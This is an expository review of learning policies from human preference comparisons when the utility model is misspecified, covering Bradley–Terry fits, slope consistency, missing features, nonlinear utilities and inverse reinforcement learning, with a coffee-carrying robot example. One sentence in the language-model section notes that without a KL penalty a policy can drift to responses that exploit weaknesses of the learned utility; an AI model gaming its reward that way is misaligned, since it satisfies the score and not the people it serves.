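# Learning policies from preferences when the utility model is wrong: nonlinear utilities, missing features and the limits of linear models

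## How a policy is learned from comparisons, and where the model can be wrong

Preference-based policy learning is a form of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from a person's comparisons of outcomes. The person sees two options, such as two motions of a robot arm or two answers from a chatbot, and picks the better one. An algorithm uses many of these choices to estimate a utility function, which gives every outcome a score, and then searches for the behaviour with the highest score. The approach suits tasks where people can judge the results but cannot easily describe what they want. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues start from this problem in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, noting that people struggle to specify everything they want from a robot.

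The true utility, which many papers call the reward, ranks outcomes as the user would. The learned utility is the algorithm's estimate of the true utility, and is very often a linear model, a weighted sum of a few numbers that describe the outcome. The user's true utility may not be linear, and it may depend on things those numbers leave out. How much harm this mismatch does depends on where in the pipeline it occurs.

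### A coffee cup, a laptop and ten questions

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, work with a household case small enough to follow from end to end. A robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a table, past a laptop and a person. Four numbers describe each moment of the motion: the horizontal distance to the laptop, the horizontal distance to the person, the height above the table, and how upright the cup is. This list is the feature map, written $\phi$. A trajectory $\xi$ is a sequence of such moments $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, and its features are the sums over the sequence. The linear model then scores the trajectory with one weight per feature:

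$$\phi(\xi)=\sum_{t}\phi(s_t),\qquad U_w(\xi)=w^\top\phi(\xi).$$

A user who wants the cup kept low has a negative weight on height, and a user who worries about the laptop has a large positive weight on the distance to it.

Now the user compares trajectories $A$ and $B$. The model needs a link from scores to answers, the response model, because people are not perfectly consistent. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking by paired comparison:

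$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(w^\top[\phi(A)-\phi(B)]\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The argument of $\sigma$, the difference between the two weighted sums, is the index of the comparison. The user picks $A$ half the time when the index is 0, about 73% of the time when it is 1, and 95% of the time when it is 3.

An invented example shows how one answer changes the estimate. Suppose $A$ swings wide of the laptop but passes close to the person, with feature totals of 3 for laptop distance and 1 for personal distance. $B$ does the reverse, with totals of 1 and 2, and the other features are equal. Under weights of 0.5 and 0.8, the index is $0.5\times 2-0.8\times 1=0.2$, so the user should choose $B$ about 45% of the time. Under weights of 0.5 and 0.2, the index is 0.8, and the user should choose $B$ only 31% of the time. If the user chooses $B$, the odds of the first weight vector against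 the second rise by a factor of about 1.45, which is weak evidence, as is typical of a single comparison.

With $n$ answers, where $\xi_i^+$ is the trajectory the user preferred in comparison $i$ and $\xi_i^-$ the other one, the log-likelihood of the weights is

$$\ell(w)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(w^\top[\phi(\xi_i^+)-\phi(\xi_i^-)]\big).$$

Maximum likelihood chooses the $w$ that maximizes this sum. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that for a linear model this is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. The Bayesian alternative multiplies a prior distribution over weights by the likelihood and keeps the whole resulting distribution, the posterior. Merker and colleagues use the Bayesian approach and confine the weights to a ball of radius 1.

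No number of comparisons can fully determine the utility. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so it has no effect on how people compare the options. For a chatbot, the constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, because people only compare responses to the same prompt. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) notes that requiring a policy to reach an absolute level of welfare is therefore meaningless until someone fixes the zero of the scale.

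A user has limited patience, so the choice of the next pair matters. Under active query selection the algorithm picks the pair from which the current model expects to learn most. Merker and colleagues measure this by mutual information, the expected drop in uncertainty about $w$ once the answer arrives:

$$Q^*=\arg\max_Q\; H(w\mid Q)-\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[H(w\mid q,Q)\big],$$

with $H$ the entropy of the posterior and $q$ the answer. A pair scores well when plausible weight vectors make confident but opposite predictions about it. If every plausible vector predicts a coin toss, the answer carries no information. In their user study each participant answered ten such questions per task, and the program updated the posterior after every one.

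Last comes the policy, the rule by which the system acts. It should have the highest expected score:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\pi}\big[w^\top\phi(\xi)\big]=\arg\max_\pi\; w^\top\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\pi}[\phi(\xi)].$$

The second form holds only because the utility is linear, which gives two policies with the same average features the same score, however widely their features vary around that average. For this step in the coffee simulations, the program simply ranks about 10,000 held-out trajectories by their utility under the posterior mean of the weights. The researchers then evaluate the top 20 using the true utility.

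For language models the objective carries an extra term. Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, $r$ the learned utility and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before this stage of training:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty on that movement. Liu and colleagues explain the penalty partly by misspecification, since without the penalty the policy can drift to responses that exploit weaknesses of the learned utility. The penalty also makes the scale of the utility matter. Doubling every score does not change the robot's best trajectory, but here it has the same effect as halving $\tau$.

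### From swarm robots to language models

*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) was motivated by swarms of small robots, where an expert can recognise good collective behaviour without knowing what reward a single robot should receive. The robot demonstrates a policy, the expert ranks it against earlier ones, an algorithm fits a linear score to the rankings, and a random search proposes the next candidate by trading off that score against novelty. The fit penalises any preferred demonstration that scores less than 1 above the one it was preferred to, and does not model the probability of the expert's answers. Working without a simulator ruled out features such as the distance to an obstacle, so the program grouped the robot's own sensor and motor readings into clusters and used the share of time spent in each as the features.

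A year later, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) added a step that actively chooses the next demonstration. The paper reported that a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on two test problems, a simulated car that must climb out of a valley and a model of cancer treatment.

Robotics researchers adopted the linear version. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) used an algorithm to generate pairs of driving trajectories so that each answer would rule out as much as possible of the remaining space of weights. They also warned that the learned utility depends strongly on the environments and trajectories seen in training, which matters more when the model is wrong. In the same year, Christiano and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a deep neural network and asked about short clips instead of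 whole trajectories. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, credit that work as the first to do so and say it opened the way to harder robotic tasks and Atari games. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, follows the same steps for text, collecting comparisons, fitting a utility and then optimising the policy.

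### Why the weighted sum is still in use

Linear models are still used alongside deep networks, partly because people can interpret their weights. A designer who sees a weight near zero on the distance to the person knows to worry that the policy will ignore that distance. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) adds a geometric reason: each answer cuts the space of weights with a flat plane, so the weights consistent with all the answers form a polytope that an algorithm can shrink question by question. It also repeats Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's argument from 2000 that designers can put the nonlinearity into the features and keep the combination linear. This works when someone knows which nonlinearity to put in.

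Linear models also need few answers. Fitting four weights with ten questions is feasible in an afternoon. By contrast, *OR Else* (2026) uses 8,000 preference pairs to train a scoring network with about a million parameters on top of a frozen language model. The tasks differ too much for a fair comparison, but the gap may help explain why robots that must learn from one person still use a weighted sum. Some researchers knowingly use a linear model that may be wrong. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) learns a linear utility because its procedure for choosing questions needs one, although the true utility in its evaluations may be nonlinear.

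Much current theory relies on the same assumption. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, call it standard, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts it for simplicity to analyze one RLHF algorithm. Such theorems usually assume linear realizability, meaning that the true utility is a weighted sum of the features in a fixed, known map. Their guarantees do not carry over to other cases without extra work.

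The utility models behind chatbots commonly end in a linear layer. In the usual construction, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), developers take a pretrained language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a layer that maps the last internal state $h(x,y)$ to a single number, $r(x,y)=w^\top h(x,y)+b$. The feature map $h$ is learned, and its output has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 in GPT-3, according to Liu and colleagues.

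The resemblance to the coffee robot is only partial, though. In *CRISP* (2026), which trains reward models for culturally appropriate answers, training adjusts the whole network along with the last layer, so the features also change to fit the comparisons. *OR Else* freezes the features but scores them with a small nonlinear network. Linear theory describes a third arrangement, with frozen features under a linear layer. Anyone applying its results to a real reward model should check which arrangement that model has.

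### Three errors, and a way to tell them apart

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the answers. This can happen in three places in this pipeline.

The response model can be wrong even when the utility model is right. Suppose the user's true utility is a weighted sum of the four coffee features, but she watches only the laptop while she compares options. Merker and colleagues observe that the Bradley–Terry model does not explicitly account for attention, so they give each feature a multiplier that drops to zero when the user ignores that feature. Without this correction, her inattention looks the same as indifference to the other features, and the robot learns that it may pass close to her.

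A utility model can have the right features but the wrong functional form. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) mentions an agent that collects gold coins in a maze full of traps. Its utility is the logarithm of the number of coins if it gets out, and zero if it does not. If the only feature is the number of coins carried out, a linear model with a positive weight predicts the preferred run in every comparison of two finished runs, because more coins are better. It can still choose the wrong policy. For example, one policy might leave with 10 coins for certain, while another leaves with 30 coins half the time and otherwise never leaves. The linear model ranks the second policy higher because it carries out 15 coins on average. Under the true utility, the first policy is better, with an expected utility of 2.30 compared with 1.70.

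Features can also be missing. If the user cares about noise but the feature map omits it, the model can assign two trajectories the same utility even though she strongly prefers one. Katz, Maleki and colleagues, in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, identify the need to design a representative feature set as a weakness of hand-coded models. Akrour and colleagues faced this difficulty in 2011, when their robots' infrared sensors could hardly distinguish another robot from an obstacle. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, describe the equivalent problem for a chatbot, which receives text and clicks but not the user's beliefs or goals. Two conversations can end in the same message but call for different replies, and a utility model that scores only the current message cannot tell them apart.

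We can distinguish the last two errors by checking whether the user would prefer one outcome to another with identical features. If so, a feature is missing, and no nonlinear function of the existing features will fix the error. If not, and a weighted sum still misrepresents the utility, the functional form is wrong.

Whether an error comes from a nonlinear utility or a missing feature depends on how the features are defined. Suppose a robot measures its distance to a person at three moments and uses the sum as a feature. A trajectory with distances 5, 5 and 5 and another with distances 1, 7 and 7 both sum to 15, yet a user who cares about the closest approach sees a large difference between them. The robot measured the right quantity at each moment, but the smallest distance can't be recovered from the sum, so the closest approach is a missing feature at the level of whole trajectories.

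### Wrong model or too few answers

Even a correct model is unreliable after only three questions. This problem shrinks as answers accumulate, provided the questions vary what needs to be learned, but more answers do not correct a misspecified model. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* notes that in RLHF with a linear utility, the approximation error need not shrink with more preference data. Zolnouri and Cayci's error bound has one term that vanishes as human comparisons accumulate, another that reflects the mismatch in the learned model of the hidden situation, and a small bias from the regularisation that keeps the estimate stable. When the model is wrong, unlimited data lead to "pseudo-true" weights, which depend on the comparisons asked. A Bayesian posterior can also concentrate on these weights, so a narrow posterior is not evidence that the model is right.

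Poor coverage falls between the two. If every pair the robot shows keeps the cup equally upright, a million answers cannot reveal the weight on uprightness, even under a perfect model. More of the same data will not help, so the robot needs to show pairs that differ in uprightness. Coverage is therefore worth checking before blaming the utility model.

### What counts as success

Researchers judge a learned utility by three standards, and results on one do not carry over automatically to the others.

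The most demanding is to recover the weights. It makes sense when true weights exist, as they do in Merker and colleagues' simulations, where the simulated user's utility is itself linear. When the true utility is nonlinear there may be no true weight vector to recover. Even in the linear case it can be out of reach: Li and colleagues show that exact recovery is impossible when the features in the data fail to span the space, and they bound the loss of the policy instead. (Their analysis takes the true rewards as given, so it leaves out the errors of learning from comparisons.)

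Predicting answers is the easiest standard to check, since it requires only held-out comparisons. *OR Else* reports pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. But accuracy is an average over the collected pairs, and the policy search selects outcomes with extreme scores, which are often unlike any in the data. A model can be right about nearly all ordinary pairs and badly wrong about those outcomes.

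Choosing a good policy is the standard that matters to the user. Its measure is regret, the true utility lost by following the learned policy instead of the best available one:

$$\text{regret}(\hat\pi)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\pi}[U^*(\xi)]-\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\hat\pi}[U^*(\xi)],$$

where $U^*$ is the true utility. Akrour and colleagues already put this first in 2012, when they called an accurate estimate of a policy's value only a means to a competent policy. It can be a forgiving standard. The two weight vectors in the coffee example differ fourfold in how much they value distance from the person, yet if $A$ and $B$ are the only trajectories available, both select $A$. Add a trajectory that stays far from the person and skims the laptop, with totals of 0 and 4, and they part: the first vector now selects the newcomer, with a score of 3.2 against 2.3 for $A$, and the second stays with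 $A$.

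## When only the model of the user's answers is wrong

Even if the user's utility is a weighted sum of the four coffee features, the Bradley–Terry model can be wrong about how she answers. She may sometimes misclick, or the probability that she picks the better option may not follow a logistic curve as the utility gap between the options grows. Logistic regression then fits the wrong curve, and its predicted probabilities stay wrong however many questions she answers. But the learned weights can still be in the right proportions, which is all a robot needs to maximize her utility.

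An invented user picks the better trajectory on 80% of questions and tosses a coin on the rest, so she is right 90% of the time, whether the options are close or far apart. If the feature differences between the paired trajectories are Gaussian, and the index has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, logistic regression with unlimited answers gives weights about 2.3 times the true ones. Instead of 90%, the fitted model predicts that she will choose the better option 56% of the time at an index of 0.1 and 99% of the time at an index of 2, but the ratio between any two weights is correct.

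### Why the proportions survive

Econometricians call this property slope consistency. Ruud (1983), in *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, gave conditions under which a fit with the wrong response curve can still yield a multiple of the true weights. Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, allowed any true curve and covered a broad family of estimators that minimize a convex criterion. Chang, Park and Yan (2026), in *Slope Consistency of Quasi-Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Binary Choice Models*, proved a part that the earlier work had left open for logistic regression and similar methods.

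Write $x=\phi(A)-\phi(B)$ for the feature differences in a comparison, $w$ for the true weights and $v=w^\top x$ for the index. Besides some technical requirements, the result needs two things:

- **Index condition.** The chance that the user picks $A$ depends on $x$ only through $v$. Call this chance $\Pi(v)$.
- **Straight-line condition.** Among pairs with the same index, the average feature difference is a linear function of the index: $\mathbb{E}[x\mid v]=av+b$ for some fixed vectors $a$ and $b$.

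The index condition allows random lapses, a different response curve, and noise that depends on the difference in utility between the options. It rules out the user who watches only the laptop, because she would answer differently on two pairs with the same index. The straight-line condition holds when the feature differences are Gaussian or, more generally, elliptical, meaning that the contours of equal density are ellipsoids.

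Logistic regression chooses an intercept $\alpha$ and weights $\beta$. At the maximum of the likelihood, with unlimited data, its prediction errors average zero, and so do their products with each feature:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Pi(v)-\sigma(\alpha+\beta^\top x)\big]=0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\big(\Pi(v)-\sigma(\alpha+\beta^\top x)\big)\,x\big]=0.$$

With four features, that makes five equations. Now try weights proportional to the true ones, $\beta=cw$, with $\alpha=r$. The prediction becomes $\sigma(cv+r)$, so the error $e(v)=\Pi(v)-\sigma(cv+r)$ depends on the index alone. The straight-line condition then gives

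$$\mathbb{E}[e(v)\,x]=\mathbb{E}\big[e(v)\,\mathbb{E}[x\mid v]\big]=a\,\mathbb{E}[e(v)\,v]+b\,\mathbb{E}[e(v)].$$

All five equations hold if $\mathbb{E}[e(v)]=0$ and $\mathbb{E[e(v)v]}=0$, two equations in the unknowns $c$ and $r$. The log-likelihood is strictly concave, so if these equations have a solution, it gives the only maximum.

The remaining step is to show that a solution exists and that $c$ is positive. With $c=0$ the robot would learn nothing, and with a negative $c$ it would learn the opposite of what the user wants. According to Chang and colleagues, Ruud assumed that a solution existed, and Li and Duan's conditions guaranteed one but did not determine the sign of $c$. The 2026 proof increases $c$ from zero while adjusting $r$ to keep the average prediction correct. According to the proof, $\mathbb{E}[e(v)v]$ starts positive and later turns negative, so it must cross zero at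 some positive $c$.

For comparisons there is a shorter route, provided the program decides at random which option to call $A$. Swapping the labels turns $v$ into $-v$ and $\Pi$ into $1-\Pi$, so the average error is zero with $r=0$, and one equation remains:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big(\Pi(v)-\sigma(cv)\big)\,v\big]=0.$$

At $c=0$ the left side is $\mathbb{E}[(\Pi(v)-\tfrac12)v]$, which is positive if the user picks the better option more often than not. As $c$ grows, the model's predictions approach certainty but her answers do not, so the left side becomes negative. The equation therefore has a solution at some positive $c$ in between.

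The general proof requires the cases answered "yes" to have a higher average index than those answered "no". Its stated assumptions do not guarantee this, because they require only that "yes" be the likelier answer when the index is positive. If nearly every index were positive and answers grew noisier as the index rose, the fitted weights could point the wrong way. Random labelling prevents this by making positive and negative indices equally common.

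Multiplying the weights by a positive $c$ leaves the robot's best policy unchanged, so under these conditions the wrong response model causes no regret once there is enough data. But $c$ does matter for a policy with a KL penalty. A designer can still test whether a weight is zero or whether two weights are equal, since neither depends on the scale. Chang and colleagues recommend standard errors that allow for a wrong model. Other methods assume no particular response curve. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) develops one that learns a policy directly.

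### A curved utility over the same index

The argument also applies when more than the response curve is wrong. Suppose the true utility is $g(w^\top\phi)$, where $g$ is increasing but nonlinear; for example, extra distance from the laptop may be worth less when the distance is already large. The following derivation does not come from the papers above.

Let the user compare two options drawn independently from the same Gaussian distribution. Write $d$ for the difference between their weighted sums and $s$ for the total of the two. If $F$ is any increasing response curve with $F(0)=\tfrac12$, then

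$$P(A\succ B\mid d,s)=F\!\left(g\!\left(\tfrac{s+d}{2}\right)-g\!\left(\tfrac{s-d}{2}\right)\right).$$

Her answer now depends on the total as well as the difference, but the index condition still holds. The covariance between $\phi(A)-\phi(B)$ and $\phi(A)+\phi(B)$ is $\Sigma-\Sigma=0$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of each option's features. Gaussian vectors with zero covariance are independent, so averaging over the total leaves a probability that depends on $d$ alone. The straight-line condition also holds because the feature differences are Gaussian, and the user still favours the option with the higher weighted sum because $g$ is increasing. Logistic regression therefore recovers the direction of $w$ again.

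Correct weights are enough for choosing between known outcomes, since $w^\top\phi$ and $g(w^\top\phi)$ rank them identically, but not for choosing between uncertain ones. Suppose the utility is the square root of the weighted sum, and one policy delivers a sum of 4 for certain while another delivers 0 or 10 with equal chances. The user values the sure outcome at 2 and the gamble at $\tfrac12\sqrt{10}\approx1.58$. A linear model with the correct weights scores the gamble higher, by 5 to 4. Following it gives a regret of 0.42, about a fifth of the utility available.

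She would take any sure sum above 2.5 over the gamble, but the linear model values the gamble at 5, so the robot gambles against her wishes whenever the sure sum is between 2.5 and 5. The coin collector in the maze had the same problem, and rescaling the weights does not help.

Some gaps in what comparisons reveal are harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives the example of random rewards. If a person compares trajectories by their expected return, the comparisons cannot reveal the spread of the rewards, but the spread is not needed to find a policy that maximizes expected return. Not knowing the curve $g$ can be harmful, because the best policy under uncertainty depends on it.

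### Yes-or-no features and hand-picked questions

With other questions, logistic regression can badly misestimate the weights of the user who tosses a coin one time in five. Suppose her true weights are 0.8 for distance from the person and 0.2 for distance from the laptop, and the robot asks only questions that change one distance by one unit and leave the other alone. She answers 90% of each kind correctly. The model predicts 90% when its index is $\ln 9\approx2.2$, so it estimates both weights as 2.2.

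Now the robot can choose a motion that stays two units farther from the laptop but passes one unit closer to the person. This motion raises the learned utility by 2.2 but lowers the true utility by 0.4.

The straight-line condition fails here. The average difference in laptop distance is −1 at an index of −0.2, 1 at 0.2 and 0 at 0.8, and no straight line passes through all three points. Yes-or-no features easily produce patterns like this because their differences can only be −1, 0 or 1. The size of the resulting error depends on how wrong the response model is. If her answers followed the normal curve of a probit model, which is very close to the logistic curve, the same questions would give a weight ratio of 4.1 instead of 4.

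Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe in general what a Bradley–Terry fit converges to when no scores reproduce the data. If $\omega$ is the true probability that the user prefers $A$ to $B$ and $r$ is the fitted score, the fit minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\{A,B\}\sim\tilde P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\omega(A\succ B)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(A)-r(B))\big)\Big],$$

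where the KL divergence compares two yes-or-no probabilities and $\tilde P$ records how often each pair appears in the data. The model therefore fits common pairs more closely than rare ones. In the coffee example, let a third of the questions offer one unit more distance from the laptop for one unit less from the person, with the two original kinds making up the rest. She turns that trade down 90% of the time. No pair of weights fits all three kinds of question, and the best compromise is about 1.6 for the laptop and 3.3 for the person. The ratio has moved from 1 to 2 although the user has not changed, and the robot is now exactly indifferent about the bad motion.

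Continuous features can also violate the theorem's conditions. The difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is symmetric, but it need not be elliptical. The extension to curved utilities further assumes that the sum and difference of the two draws are independent, which, by a theorem of Sergei Bernstein, is true only if the draws are Gaussian. Because these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, the proportions may still hold without them, though this is no longer guaranteed.

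Chang and colleagues mention a repair from earlier econometric work, which weights each observation by the normal density at its feature values divided by an estimate of the actual density, so that the data behave as if they were Gaussian. The method needs observations wherever the normal density is appreciable, and yes-or-no features have no density to estimate. With the hundreds of features in a language model's last layer, the estimate would be very poor. Active query selection adds to the difficulty, because choosing informative pairs need not keep the feature differences elliptical.

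Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly if, for each prompt, one source generates the winning response and another independently generates the losing one. A developer who controls how the data are generated can arrange this with a "good" and a "bad" generator. The score is then $\log(p_+/p_-)$, the log ratio of the good and bad generators' probabilities of producing the response. This score measures how the generators differ, so it matches the user's utility only if the developer has built them to differ in what the user values. A linear model also has to be able to represent the score.

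### How much harm a small error does

Real users are probably closer to the model than the coin-tosser, so it matters whether a small error in the response model can do much harm. For linear comparisons, a standard convexity argument gives an answer. Let $p(x)$ be the true chance of picking $A$, which may now depend on the features in any way, and let $\tilde w$ be the fitted weights under unlimited data. Then

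$$\|\tilde w-w\|\;\le\;\frac{1}{m}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big|p(x)-\sigma(w^\top x)\big|\,\|x\|\,\Big],$$

where $m$ is the smallest curvature of the expected loss between $w$ and $\tilde w$. The error in the weights is at most proportional to the average error in the predicted probabilities. The factor $1/m$ is large when the questions hardly vary some feature, or when most of them are so easy that the answer is nearly certain.

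A small error in the weights can still reverse a weak preference. If a slight bias in how the robot presents the videos lowers the user's chance of choosing the more distant motion from 51% to 49%, the learned weight has the wrong sign. She loses little if she is close to indifferent, but she could lose a lot if her answers are noisy for some other reason, such as videos too blurred to judge.

The remaining results in this section concern demonstrations. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes a person's actions and infers the reward that would explain them. It uses a behavioural model instead of a response model. A common choice is Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of an action grows exponentially with the best total reward the person can expect after taking it. A behavioural model can be wrong in more ways than a response model because the person has to plan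 ahead as well as judge.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one alarming result and one reassuring one. The alarming result applies when actions are continuous, like the power of a thruster. They construct a hypothetical person who matches the assumed model almost exactly, except for very narrow spikes of probability at the actions in the data. The KL divergence between person and model can be as small as one likes for every state and reward, yet the squared error in the inferred parameters exceeds half its largest possible value. They choose the person's bias after seeing the data, and they consider this construction unlikely in practice.

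Their reassuring result assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the reward parameters $\theta$, for the person and the model alike. With $\kappa$ measuring the strength of that concavity, $\pi^*$ the person's behaviour and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed model,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{\kappa}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\big\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big],$$

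where the average on the right runs over the states the person visits. A better behavioural model therefore lowers the bound on the reward error. Roughly, the concavity assumption requires that an action which has lost appeal as a parameter rises does not regain it as the parameter rises further. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

They tested the prediction in small grid worlds, with simulated people who underestimated randomness or cared too much about the near future, and in Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Ten people also played a version of the game. They misjudged gravity, so they tended to crash before moving far enough sideways. The error in the inferred reward fell as the researchers moved the assumed model from near-optimal play towards a policy trained to imitate these players. This is encouraging,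 but each task had only one unknown number, such as the value of the goal or the position of the pad, so the experiments did not test whether a learner gets the trade-offs between several features right.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between reward parameters. A tiny reward function and its negative are close by this measure, yet they rank all policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues' analysis also assumes that a single reward fits the data best, which is not true in most real problems.

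*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gives exact conditions under which a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can still infer a useful reward. The learner is certain to find a reward with the correct optimal policies if and only if the person takes every action with nonzero probability and the best actions with the highest probability. To rank all policies correctly, the learner needs the person to be Boltzmann-rational, but it can be wrong about the temperature, the parameter that sets how random the actions are. A wrong temperature only rescales the reward, much like the harmless factor $c$ in the comparison case. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour is not robust to any misspecification.

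These guarantees also require that the learner can represent a reward that reproduces the observed behaviour exactly. A weighted sum of a few features often cannot do that. The coin-tossing user always favours the better option, but the linear model's two weights are too few to match her answers.

The 2024 paper measures the distance between rewards instead of only judging whether the learned reward is correct. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in reverse. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality stays within $\epsilon$ of the person's true reward exactly when she acts as the model would predict for some reward within $\epsilon$ of her own. This condition is hard to check, so Skalse and Abate also examine particular errors, and they conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is "highly sensitive" to misspecification.

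One of these errors is an arbitrary small change in behaviour. No continuous behavioural model gives a useful guarantee against it, because some rewards leave a person almost indifferent between all policies. Two such rewards can rank the policies in opposite orders and still produce nearly the same behaviour, so a small change can make one reward look like the other. This is the same as the 51% problem, and it also applies to comparisons.

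Even a small error in the discount factor, which sets how quickly future rewards lose value, can lead to a badly wrong reward. Adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$, with any function $\Phi$, does not affect the behaviour of someone who discounts by $\gamma$, because the added terms cancel along the path. Under a slightly different discount factor they do not cancel completely, and if $\Phi$ is large enough, what remains outweighs the true reward. However close the assumed discount factor is to the real one, the distance between the learned and true rewards therefore cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5, and at that distance the two can be almost unrelated. A wrong model of how actions change the world has the same effect.

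These results concern the worst reward that might lie behind the behaviour, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of rewards might avoid some of the failures. A huge $\Phi$ is impossible when the learner knows everything except the position of a landing pad, which may be why Hong and colleagues saw only modest errors. Experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, cited in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), fall between these extremes. Wrong behavioural models led to large reward errors, and better models reduced them.

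A user who compares two finished trajectories doesn't have to plan, so her beliefs about the robot's motors need not affect her answer. The program can still use a wrong discount factor when it adds up the features over time, but then the feature totals are wrong as well as the response model.

### What the person could have chosen

A program that learns from demonstrations also has to guess what else the person could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she never noticed the cheaper one. If a robot assumes she saw both, it concludes that she likes paying more for flashy packaging.

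They simulated the problem in four grid worlds with lava to avoid and a goal to reach. For each type of mistake, they ran 24 cases and measured how much true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the real choice set. The median loss was zero for every type. When the best demonstration was available to the person and the robot's assumed set was too large or too small, the average loss was also close to zero, and assuming too large a set helped slightly, by 0.04 on average.

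The worst results came when the person could not give the best demonstration and the robot also left out some of the poor ones she could have given. The average loss was 2.06, and in one case it reached 24.7. Even if she gives the best demonstration she can, it may be the worst in the set of options the robot assumes she had, so the robot concludes that she wants lava and long detours. Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err on the side of assuming too many options.

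Comparisons mostly avoid this error, because the choice set is the pair of options on the screen. The error can still occur if the user does not take in both options. Someone who watches the first video to the end and skips the second has not really rejected the second motion, but the program records that she has.

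## When the utility is nonlinear in the known features

In the Gaussian case of the previous section, a curved utility did not change the proportions of the weights because it still rose with a single weighted sum of the features. Many utilities do not rise with any single weighted sum. Suppose the coffee user minds a tilted cup only when it is close to the laptop. The robot measures both tilt and distance, so no feature is missing. But how much tilt matters depends on distance, and a linear model gives tilt the same weight at every distance.

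### What no weights can express

This user's preferences lack a property that decision analysts call additive independence. A person has it if, when choosing between gambles, she cares only about the chances of each feature's values taken one feature at a time, and is indifferent to which values occur together. For someone who maximizes expected utility, this is the same as having a utility that is a sum of separate functions, one per feature:

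$$U(x)=u_1(x_1)+u_2(x_2)+\dots+u_k(x_k).$$

Two gambles, each decided by a fair coin toss, are enough to test additive independence. In the first, the cup is either upright and far from the laptop or tilted and close to it. In the second, it is either upright and close or tilted and far. Both gambles tilt the cup half the time and bring it close half the time, so if additive independence holds, she should be indifferent between them. She isn't, because only the first can put a tilted cup next to the laptop.

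A linear model also requires each $u_i$ to be a straight line. It isn't one if the feature has an ideal value, as when a room can be too warm or too cold, or a threshold, as when distance from the laptop stops mattering beyond 30 centimetres. Neither violates additive independence when it involves only a single feature, and a designer who suspects one can add squared temperature as a feature in the first case, or a yes-or-no feature for "closer than 30 centimetres" in the second.

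Interactions break additive independence, and so do thresholds on several features together. For example, some shoppers reject any product that falls below a minimum level on any of several attributes, and Jedidi and Kohli (2005) study generalizations of this conjunctive rule. An ideal point in several features also breaks additive independence if the user's loss is the distance from the ideal, but not if it is the squared distance. Designers can add a product of two features for each suspected interaction, but the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 6 for four features to about 75 million for the 12,288 numbers in GPT-3's last layer.

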